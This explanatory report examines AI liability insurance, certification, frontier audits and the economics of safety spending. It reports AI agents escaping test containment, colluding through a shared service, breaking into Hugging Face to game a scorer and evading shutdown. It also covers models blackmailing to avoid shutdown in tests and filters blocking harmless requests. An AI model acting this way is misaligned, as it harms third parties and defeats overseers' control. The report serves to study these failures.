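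Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain the standard exclusions. Insurers don't have to use a form that a regulator has permitted, and most customers would first see it when they renewed a policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were increasingly requesting permission probably because they were preparing to use the exclusions, but that it was too early to know how broad the exclusions would be.

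John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objects to broad AI exclusions. He warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, added that it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Suppose an engineer uses AI to draft a safety manual, two colleagues edit it, and the final version omits a step. If a worker is then hurt, the insurer and the company could spend years arguing over whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

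Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has reason to dislike exclusions. Studer's point is still good, and it will become stronger as companies use AI in more of their work. The small number of claims is weaker support for Doyle's position, because insurers are worried about losses that have not happened yet. Silent coverage can also lead to disputes, because its wording predates AI agents.

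Saini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their agents escaped from controlled tests and attacked other companies' computers without being told to. A victim's cyber policy might pay to repair the damage even if the policy doesn't mention AI. The victim's insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer, whose own insurance might exclude such claims.

### When one model fails everywhere

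Trout and colleagues estimate that three providers account for more than 80% of business use of the underlying models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $5 million each and charges each $100,000 a year. If 800 of the companies are split equally among those three providers, about 267 depend on each one. A fault in one provider's model that caused a full claim at all 267 would cost the insurer $1.3 billion, or more than 13 years of premiums.

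Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. This would make it safer for insurers to cover other AI losses, but it would leave businesses uninsured against faults they could neither inspect nor prevent. AIUC-1 does little to fill this gap. It requires a company to examine its model supplier's data handling, security and legal compliance but, according to LatticeFlow's summary, not the reliability of the supplier's model.

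### Audits of frontier developers

A check on severe risks has to examine the companies that build the models, including their unreleased systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence each such audit deserves. Several people involved in the paper have an interest in more auditing because they work for METR, AIUC or UL Solutions, and Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes auditing.

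At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can mainly judge particular systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading developers was level 2, where the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the developer's word and examines the company as a whole. Auditors cannot yet carry out level 3 or level 4 audits. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the developer.

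They also propose that a finding lapse when the facts it rests on change. For example, an audit might have to start again after a new release or a serious incident. This would address a weakness of AIUC-1's fixed interval, but developers change their systems so often that auditors would need automated monitoring to keep up.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has published some of the most detailed outside reviews. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a report on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended, a problem known as misalignment. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. It concedes that the models may recognise when they are being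 tested more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public and judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, but they could not confirm that Anthropic had described its tests accurately or included every important result.

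METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing the withheld examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The published criticism is some evidence that METR was not simply trying to please Anthropic.

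METR then got much more access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

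However, outsiders could check less of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help competitors move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose the redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

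SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Payment is less of a problem in at least some of this work, since METR (2026) evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement. But an evaluator that depends on a developer's permission could lose its access by being too critical, just as a paid auditor could lose a client.

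### What each product does about each harm

The table leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no test for any particular harm, and UL's services, which vary by product. The table's last column covers METR's October and November reviews of Anthropic, which examined misalignment and automated research but not whether people could use the models to build weapons. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute do test some models for that.

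| Harm | AIUC-1 certificate | Insurance written for AI | General liability policy with CG 40 47 | METR's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Outside tests every three months | Often pays, sometimes only if performance has fallen | Excludes injury and property damage; purely financial losses usually need another policy | Not examined |
| Data leak | Safeguards required; AIUC tests for leaks | AIUC's policies pay | Excludes privacy claims that count as personal injury; a cyber policy may pay | Not examined |
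| Damage by an agent | Outside tests of how it uses tools, every three months | Some policies pay, up to their limits | Excludes injury and property damage | Only as part of misalignment |
| Failure of a shared model | Checks on the supplier's security and data handling | Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude it | Excludes injury and property damage | Not examined |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Guardrails required; no outside test specified | Limits far below the possible damage | Excludes injury and property damage | Not examined |
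| Loss of control over an AI system | Tests for unauthorised actions by the certified agent only | Limits far below the possible damage | Excludes injury and property damage | Main subject in October; METR agreed the risk was low but found the evidence inadequate to rule out misalignment |

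## Which AI safety measures will customers pay for?

A company may have to honour a refund policy that its AI agent invented, so it has reason to pay for an agent that makes fewer mistakes. It has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon. This would explain why AIUC-1 requires outside tests for invented facts every three months but specifies none for mass-casualty misuse. Trout sets out more generally when buyers push sellers to prevent accidents.

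### Who gets hurt, and how often?

Trout's division of accidents by victim and size also applies to older industries:

| | Customers harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Injuries from a power tool without safety features; minor harm from a chatbot's bad advice | Regular small leaks from a waste plant; a model's copying of someone else's work |
| Large (over $100 million) and rare | A plane crash due to a manufacturing defect; widespread shutdowns after a coding agent adds a bug | A reactor meltdown; cybercrimes by a model that escapes during testing |

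Buyers who expect a product to fail can pay less for it or buy a competitor's. Trout cites economic models in which this pressure partly or fully substitutes for liability law. The pressure weakens when buyers can't tell how safe a product is, and certificates can help in such cases.

Third parties aren't customers, so they can't punish a company by no longer buying from it. A factory's neighbours can sue, but a court can't make the factory's owner pay more than the owner has. Managers usually hold a post for only a few years, so they may have left before a rare accident happens. People also tend to either ignore very small probabilities or greatly exaggerate them. Trout therefore expects market discipline to be weakest for large accidents that harm third parties. The victims of an AI-assisted attack are in much the same position as the factory's neighbours.

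False answers are a good example of a problem that the market pushes developers to fix. Trout thinks they have slowed the use of AI in core financial work, so a developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage. But customers don't always notice when a product harms them, and someone who likes a flattering chatbot may keep paying for it. Trout mentions chatbots that slowly reinforce their users' delusions, and data collection that most users know nothing about.

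### What is a safety measure worth to the developer?

A developer's yearly gain from a safety measure is roughly

gain = *d* × *r*

where *d* is the fall in the yearly probability of an accident, or the number of accidents prevented if they are frequent. The loss that each accident would cause the developer, through lower prices, a damaged reputation or liability, is *r*. It can't exceed what the developer has to lose.

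Suppose a developer with $200 billion to lose is considering two measures. The figures are invented:

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Halves a 1% failure rate on 10 million tasks a year | Cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% |
| Damage from each failure | $10,000 to the customer | $2 trillion, mostly to third parties |
| Yearly value to everyone | 50,000 × $10,000 = $500 million | 0.1% × $2 trillion = $2 billion |
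| Yearly value to the developer | Up to $500 million | 0.1% × $200 billion = $200 million |
| Yearly cost | $300 million | $300 million |

The developer buys A and turns down B, even though a dollar spent on B would prevent almost $7 of expected harm and a dollar spent on A prevents less than $2.

Even A is worth buying only if the developer can recover at least 60% of its customers' savings through higher prices or extra sales. The number of competitors matters too, because safety research costs much the same however many customers a developer has. If five developers shared the 10 million tasks equally, A would be worth at most $100 million to each, and none would buy it alone. Trout makes this point about safety research in general, and adds that rivals can often copy the results without paying.

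Customers would pay very little extra for B. A company that stood to lose $10 million in the catastrophe would value B at $10,000 a year, and it would get the same protection even if it bought from a rival or didn't use AI at all. Customers who care about strangers might pay more, but each could also rely on the others to pay.

The answer for B changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Yearly gain from B | Worth $300 million? |
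|---|---|---|
| The developer has $200 billion to lose | $200 million | No |
| It has $400 billion to lose | $400 million | Yes |
| It has $1 trillion to lose, but there is only a one in four chance that anyone could hold it responsible | $250 million | No |
| It has $200 billion to lose, and B also cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion incident from 10% to 4% | $320 million | Yes |
| It has $200 billion to lose, and its rivals would lose $300 billion between them | $500 million for the whole industry | Yes, if they share the cost |

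A developer with more than $300 billion to lose would buy B to protect itself, if it expected to bear the whole loss. Some AI developers are now that large. In 2025, Trout asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. The largest technology companies easily could, but several start-ups probably couldn't. The leading start-ups are now worth far more.

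Trout concludes that being judgment-proof isn't the main problem for large developers, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep even $80 billion in cash for accidents. Competition probably influences them more. If safety measure B would pay for itself, but the same $300 million would earn $600 million when spent on a more capable model, a developer that can't afford both will choose the model.

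Reputation does little to change the result in a catastrophe, because a developer that has already lost everything can't lose more when customers stop trusting it. Reputation matters more in smaller incidents, which the developer survives and has to explain. If B prevents enough of those, it can be worth buying even for a developer that ignores most of the damage a catastrophe would do.

A catastrophe could also turn the public against every developer, as Three Mile Island turned many people against nuclear power. In the last row of the table, B is worth buying for the industry as a whole, but each company would rather another paid. Good intentions would not entirely solve this because, as Trout points out, the more developers decide independently whether a system is safe to release, the more likely it is that one of them gets it wrong. If each of ten developers had a 5% chance of a disastrous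 misjudgment, there would be a 40% chance of at least one.

### Sorting real measures

Few real measures are as clear-cut as A and B. The table sorts seven by who benefits most:

| Measure | Who benefits most | Would customers pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false answers | Customers | Yes |
| Resistance to injected instructions, such as text in an email that tries to take over the agent reading it | Customers and the people whose data the agent can reach | Yes |
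| Monitoring of agents | Customers, for agents they use; the developer and third parties, for models in training | Yes for the agents they use, rarely for training |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside | Customers who must explain a decision; everyone, if it reveals hidden aims | For some uses |
| Security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The developer, since a thief could copy its product; third parties, since a thief could remove the safeguards | Rarely, but the developer has its own reasons |
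| Safeguards against biological misuse | Third parties | Rarely, and some customers lose useful answers |
| Tests for loss of control | Third parties, and the developer if a model might attack its systems | Rarely |

Businesses already sell some AI safety measures. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a guide for founders published by the AI safety research organisation Apart, lists a product that protects companies against prompt injection and data leaks. It also predicts a market for interpretability in fields like medical imaging, where doctors need to trace how a system reached its conclusion.

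For measures with mixed benefits, how far the developer takes them matters. A hospital might pay for a tool that shows which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, but the tool might not reveal whether a model was hiding its aims. Similarly, a developer will improve the security of its weights until further security would cost more than the sales it expects to save. That level of security may stop a competitor but not a government that wants the model for cyberattacks.

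### What do AI companies publish?

If developers spend money where customers reward them, their research should favour problems that customers notice. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, produced 383 of them, and six American universities produced the rest.

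Over time, the companies focused more on alignment (making a model behave as intended) and on testing models before release, and less on problems after release, such as bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a group of topics that included persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance, false answers and coding errors.

This does not necessarily contradict the arithmetic, even though customers care a great deal about false answers and coding errors. A company has little reason to publish the work its customers pay most for, since rivals would read it. Strauss and colleagues cite evidence that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. They also searched only titles and abstracts for most of these topics, so they could have missed papers that covered a topic under another name.

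The growth in alignment research is also consistent with companies responding to their customers. Strauss and colleagues count training on human feedback as alignment, and this training also makes a chatbot follow instructions, which helps sell it. The neglect of persuasion and addictive features fits a commercial explanation better. A company that studied them might find that its product was harming users who had no wish to stop using it, and it would have good reason not to publish the result.

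Delaney, Guest and Williams had already mapped developers' safety research and incentives in 2024. They covered only technical work before release, so their study could not show whether companies were neglecting problems that arise in use. Strauss and colleagues took some of their data from that study, so the two are not fully independent.

The companies' choices also influence other researchers. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies had published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities, but that other researchers had cited the companies' papers about 120,000 times, compared with about 79,000 times for the universities' papers. If companies don't study a topic, academics may be slower to take it up, and they often lack the data on real use they would need.

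For severe risks, Trout relies on different evidence. Some companies reportedly rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of such research included biased AI, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks were especially neglected. The survey measures opinion, and the other evidence is a handful of news stories. Developers' behavior in 2026, when safety began to cost them much more, is better evidence.

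### Who paid for OpenAI's pauses?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with their usual safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

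OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays" to the company's research from the new security rules.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These examine what the model did and, where possible, the reasoning it wrote down. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to stop the work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real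 aims, a problem OpenAI says it has tried to minimise in training. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

The new system soon stopped working as planned. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

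OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and decided to replace the run that had escaped with a new one. In November it published new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These measures resemble B more than A. They mainly protect the developer and outsiders from models that customers may never use, so the arithmetic suggests that customers wouldn't pay for them. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the cost will squeeze profit margins. If so, OpenAI's investors would bear it first, though OpenAI could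 later recover some of it through its general prices.

OpenAI had several reasons to spend the money:

- The July incident damaged some of its own systems and led to a Senate investigation.
- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model whose abilities reach a "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to sell it. OpenAI announced on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that its Astra model was the first to reach that level in cybersecurity.
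- California and the European Union have begun to regulate frontier developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit those rules, and notes that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires.
- Some of the people in charge presumably believed that it was dangerous to continue.

It is hard to know how much each of these mattered, but the timing suggests that the incidents mattered a lot. OpenAI already had the Preparedness Framework and was monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but it began monitoring every training run in which a model used tools only after its models had broken into another company. This looks like the fourth row of the earlier table, where a measure pays for itself partly by preventing incidents that the developer would survive.

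The sale of Astra was probably another reason. Under its own framework, OpenAI could not develop or release the model without the safeguards, so customers who later paid for Astra helped pay for the safeguards, even if they would have bought it just as readily without them. A company can fund almost any safety measure this way, as long as something makes the measure a condition of sale. Here the condition was a rule that OpenAI had written and could change.

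Pausing also gives rivals a chance to catch up. In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. By late September, the chief executives of both companies supported slower development. OpenAI now says governments should help set the pace of frontier development through "government interventions that shift incentives". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A large developer may like rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, but if OpenAI thought customers would reward this kind of caution, it would have less need to ask governments to change the incentives.

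### Safeguards that turn customers away

It is harder to argue that customers will pay for Anthropic's misuse safeguards, because the safeguards make the product worse for some paying customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

Filters like these can inconvenience many harmless users for each dangerous one they catch. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a billion requests, it would catch 990 dangerous ones and flag about a million harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 for each dangerous one caught. The real rates may be very different, but a biologist whose ordinary questions keep getting weaker answers has a reason to try another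 developer's model.

Anthropic reduces this cost by letting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. These customers are among the most likely to trigger the filters, so this probably saves some sales. The safeguards also made other sales possible. In April, Anthropic had restricted an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, but stronger safeguards allowed it to offer a model of the same class to everyone.

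Customers therefore paid for a powerful model and accepted the safeguards that came with it. Such sales can fund protection for third parties as long as the model is good enough that customers will put up with the filters. This becomes harder if a competitor sells an equally capable model without filters.

### Can start-ups make a business of safety?

Some investors hope to fund safety by backing companies that sell it directly. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston compares AI with air travel, which people use without hesitation because it has become so safe, and with cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry. Ralston runs the Safe AI Fund, which has invested in AIUC and two other companies, one that verifies where AI computing takes place and one that defends small businesses against hackers.

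Neither comparison is strong evidence about severe risks, because compulsory rules helped to make flying safe and companies buy security software mainly to protect themselves. Ralston concedes that some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and thinks they need public investment, international cooperation and long-term research.

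The strongest argument for safety start-ups is financial. Apart's guide, which is a few years old, put yearly investment in AI development at $67 billion, about 270 times the $250 million for AI safety. But a reader objected that the larger figure already included a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and someone replying for Apart agreed. Companies were already paying for the kinds of safety that sell, so the gap in spending on AI safety was smaller than it looked.

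Supporters also argue that a start-up finds out quickly if nobody will buy its product, whereas a research group with a generous donor can spend years on a tool that nobody uses. A start-up whose software runs inside banks and hospitals can also see attacks and failures that outside researchers never hear about. Depending on donors is risky too. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 ended a fund that had been giving millions of dollars to AI safety projects.

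Critics reply that sales are the wrong way to judge tools meant to reduce severe risks. A tool that halves the chance of a catastrophe might find no buyers, while one that stops a chatbot from swearing could sell well. Founders who start with the first kind of tool may gradually move to the second and justify each step as necessary to keep the company alive. Apart warns of this drift, noting that "investors invest for profit". It advises founders to take investment late, keep control of the company and settle how its financial incentives fit its purpose before it grows quickly.

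How much these start-ups add to work on safety depends partly on where their staff come from. If a company that monitors banks' AI agents hires ten engineers who would otherwise have built advertising software, ten more people are working on safety. If it hires them from a charity that tests for loss of control, severe risks get less attention, unless the monitoring also helps with those.

Demand also depends on who the customers are. Ordinary businesses have little reason to buy a test for biological misuse, but a developer may need one to follow its own policy, and a law could require it to buy one. Apart expected new regulation to create much of the demand for auditing and monitoring. Ralston's fund has also backed companies working on biological threats, and their best customers may be governments and the developers they regulate.

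## Does work on reliability also reduce severe risks?

Customers pay for agents that resist hostile emails and make fewer mistakes, but hardly any will pay to prevent a catastrophe. That would matter less if the work they do pay for also prevented catastrophes. Some researchers expect the precautions that prevent ordinary losses to prevent disasters too. Others expect otherwise, because a model that behaves well every day may still behave badly in a rare situation. A more pessimistic view is that commercial safety work does harm by hiding the dangers that remain.

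### The argument for overlap

Weil, the law professor who wants insurers to replace paid auditors, argues that work on reliability and work on severe risks overlap. An insurer would want a developer to guard its models against theft, contain them securely and monitor its agents. Weil argues that largely the same precautions would reduce the chance of a disaster too big for anyone to insure. Weil cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and argues that the gravest scenarios would involve the same weakened safeguards and poor containment.

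Weil wrote this about a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, when outsiders knew few of the details. Two fuller accounts appeared in August, one by OpenAI and one by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and were not paid. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

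### What failed at OpenAI?

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the problems, some of which may have no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages on a shared service that supplied them with software, and flaws in that service gave them a way onto the internet.

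Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they mainly hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misjudged the scorer, and the attack did not improve their scores.

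OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded and crashed the shared service. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to the breach until July 19.

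Much of this supports Weil. OpenAI's commercial products had safeguards that the tests lacked. In early experiments after the breach, adding the instructions and software that customers get could cut the models' tendency to attack off-limits systems more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers with its coding tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run where the company tried it. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. These results come from OpenAI itself, which already knew what to look for, but the effects are large.

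The same facts also show that customer demand may achieve little on its own. OpenAI had built some of these safeguards for its products but left them out of the tests, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. An insurer covering only the agents that customers use would have had no reason to inspect it. Weil's proposed policies would cover everything the developer does, so the insurer would have had to pay for the damage to Hugging Face and would have had a reason to inspect the research systems too.

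Some of the qualities that customers want probably made the breach more likely. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for solving complex tasks, but its agents rarely gave up on impossible ones. The 198 unsolved problems made up 22% of the set and 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. The company thinks training its models to cooperate through an official tool led them to look for unofficial ways to cooperate.

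Better containment would not have been enough in every recent case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet through a mistake in another company's test environment and got into real computer systems. In a fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with better security controls. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that developers moved quickly to lock down their systems, but that their ability to detect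 a loss of control has not kept pace with the systems' capabilities.

Work on reliability helps least against deliberate misuse. A customer who wants help with a biological weapon already has permission to use the model, so containing the model makes no difference. A more reliable model would also give that customer more reliable help, unless it refused.

### Good behaviour that does not carry over

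A low failure rate can hide a severe risk because the dangerous cases are few. Suppose an agent carries out 10 million tasks a year and gets 10,000 of them wrong. Ten other tasks give it the chance to do enormous damage, and it does so in five. Halving the ordinary errors would prevent 5,000 failures, and customers would notice. Preventing all five disasters would reduce total failures by 0.05%, which no customer could detect from the failure rate.

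Anthropic has tested whether training against one kind of bad behaviour also prevents others. Its earlier experiments put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by unethical means. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate in three such tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

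| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens in which an AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens with reasons | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens in which an AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most surprising because, in those training examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This training matched the best result with less than 1/28 of the data, and it led to the best overall behaviour in a separate automated audit of many other situations. Training on cases like the tests had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in the separate audits.

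Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a model it sold. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the tests, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people in the real tests. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. A certifier that tested only for blackmail would have found little difference between the two.

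Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to the Claude 4 models' safety training, which was enough for chatbots but did not prepare the models to act as agents. Most of it consisted of conversations in which the model had no software tools. The researchers found that adding descriptions of tools to these conversations helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

These results suggest that work on reliability partly overlaps with work on reducing severe risks. Lessons carried over when the training gave reasons and covered varied situations, but mostly didn't when it repeated the test. However, the tests were fictional, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

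Other researchers have had more success with training against benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, and a severe failure may be one that nobody has thought to test for.

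Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, another Anthropic researcher, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

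Separation could also grow as models change. OpenAI's new monitoring partly relies on reading what a model writes as it reasons. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitoring that would have caught the agents in July might therefore miss a later model doing the same thing.

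### Can commercial safety work do harm?

An AI system that fails in public embarrasses its developer and may lead to stricter rules. If everyday safety work prevents small failures but does not reduce severe risks, governments and developers lose the warning those failures would have given. A charity that funds such work may also be paying for work the developer would soon have done for commercial reasons.

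The July breach did lead to action. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the breach as an example. Safety records also affected regulation in older industries. The sulfanilamide deaths led the United States to require evidence that new drugs were safe, whereas the good record of private boiler inspection helped British insurers keep inspection voluntary.

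Whether the lost warnings matter more than the direct benefit depends on how much of the benefit carries over. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, but a visible incident beforehand would lead to rules that cut it to 0.5%. If such an incident is 40% likely, the overall chance of a catastrophe is

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.4%

Now suppose that commercial safety work halves the chance of a visible incident but does nothing else about the catastrophe. The overall chance becomes

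0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.7%

To break even, the work would also have to cut the risk of catastrophe directly by about 18%. If the new rules would have reduced the risk only from 2% to 1.5%, a direct cut of about 5% would be enough.

The breach is mixed evidence on how much a warning achieves. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company kept testing. It changed course only after its models had harmed another company. Developers may therefore learn little from small failures, in which case little is lost by preventing them. The argument also fails once AI systems are powerful enough that the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. Smaller failures can also hurt people, few of whom are likely to see the harm as a useful warning.

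The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a different worry about commercial work. If companies use alignment methods to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", people frustrated by these systems may turn against alignment as a whole. In a reply, Casper agreed that this backlash could happen but argued that work on existential risks is not separate from near-term uses of AI.

Stronger safeguards can also let a company release a model with dangerous abilities sooner, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Many people then get a useful product at little extra risk if the safeguards hold, but if someone finds a way around them, far more people can try that workaround.

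Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst AI incidents are becoming more serious, even though models have improved on published tests of honesty and harmlessness. Their examples range from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This may be because businesses are giving better models riskier tasks, but wider use alone would also produce some worse incidents.

### Is it safety or just a better model?

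Companies can also present ordinary improvements in a model as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how easily this could happen. They used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores on which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it to give each model a single capability score.

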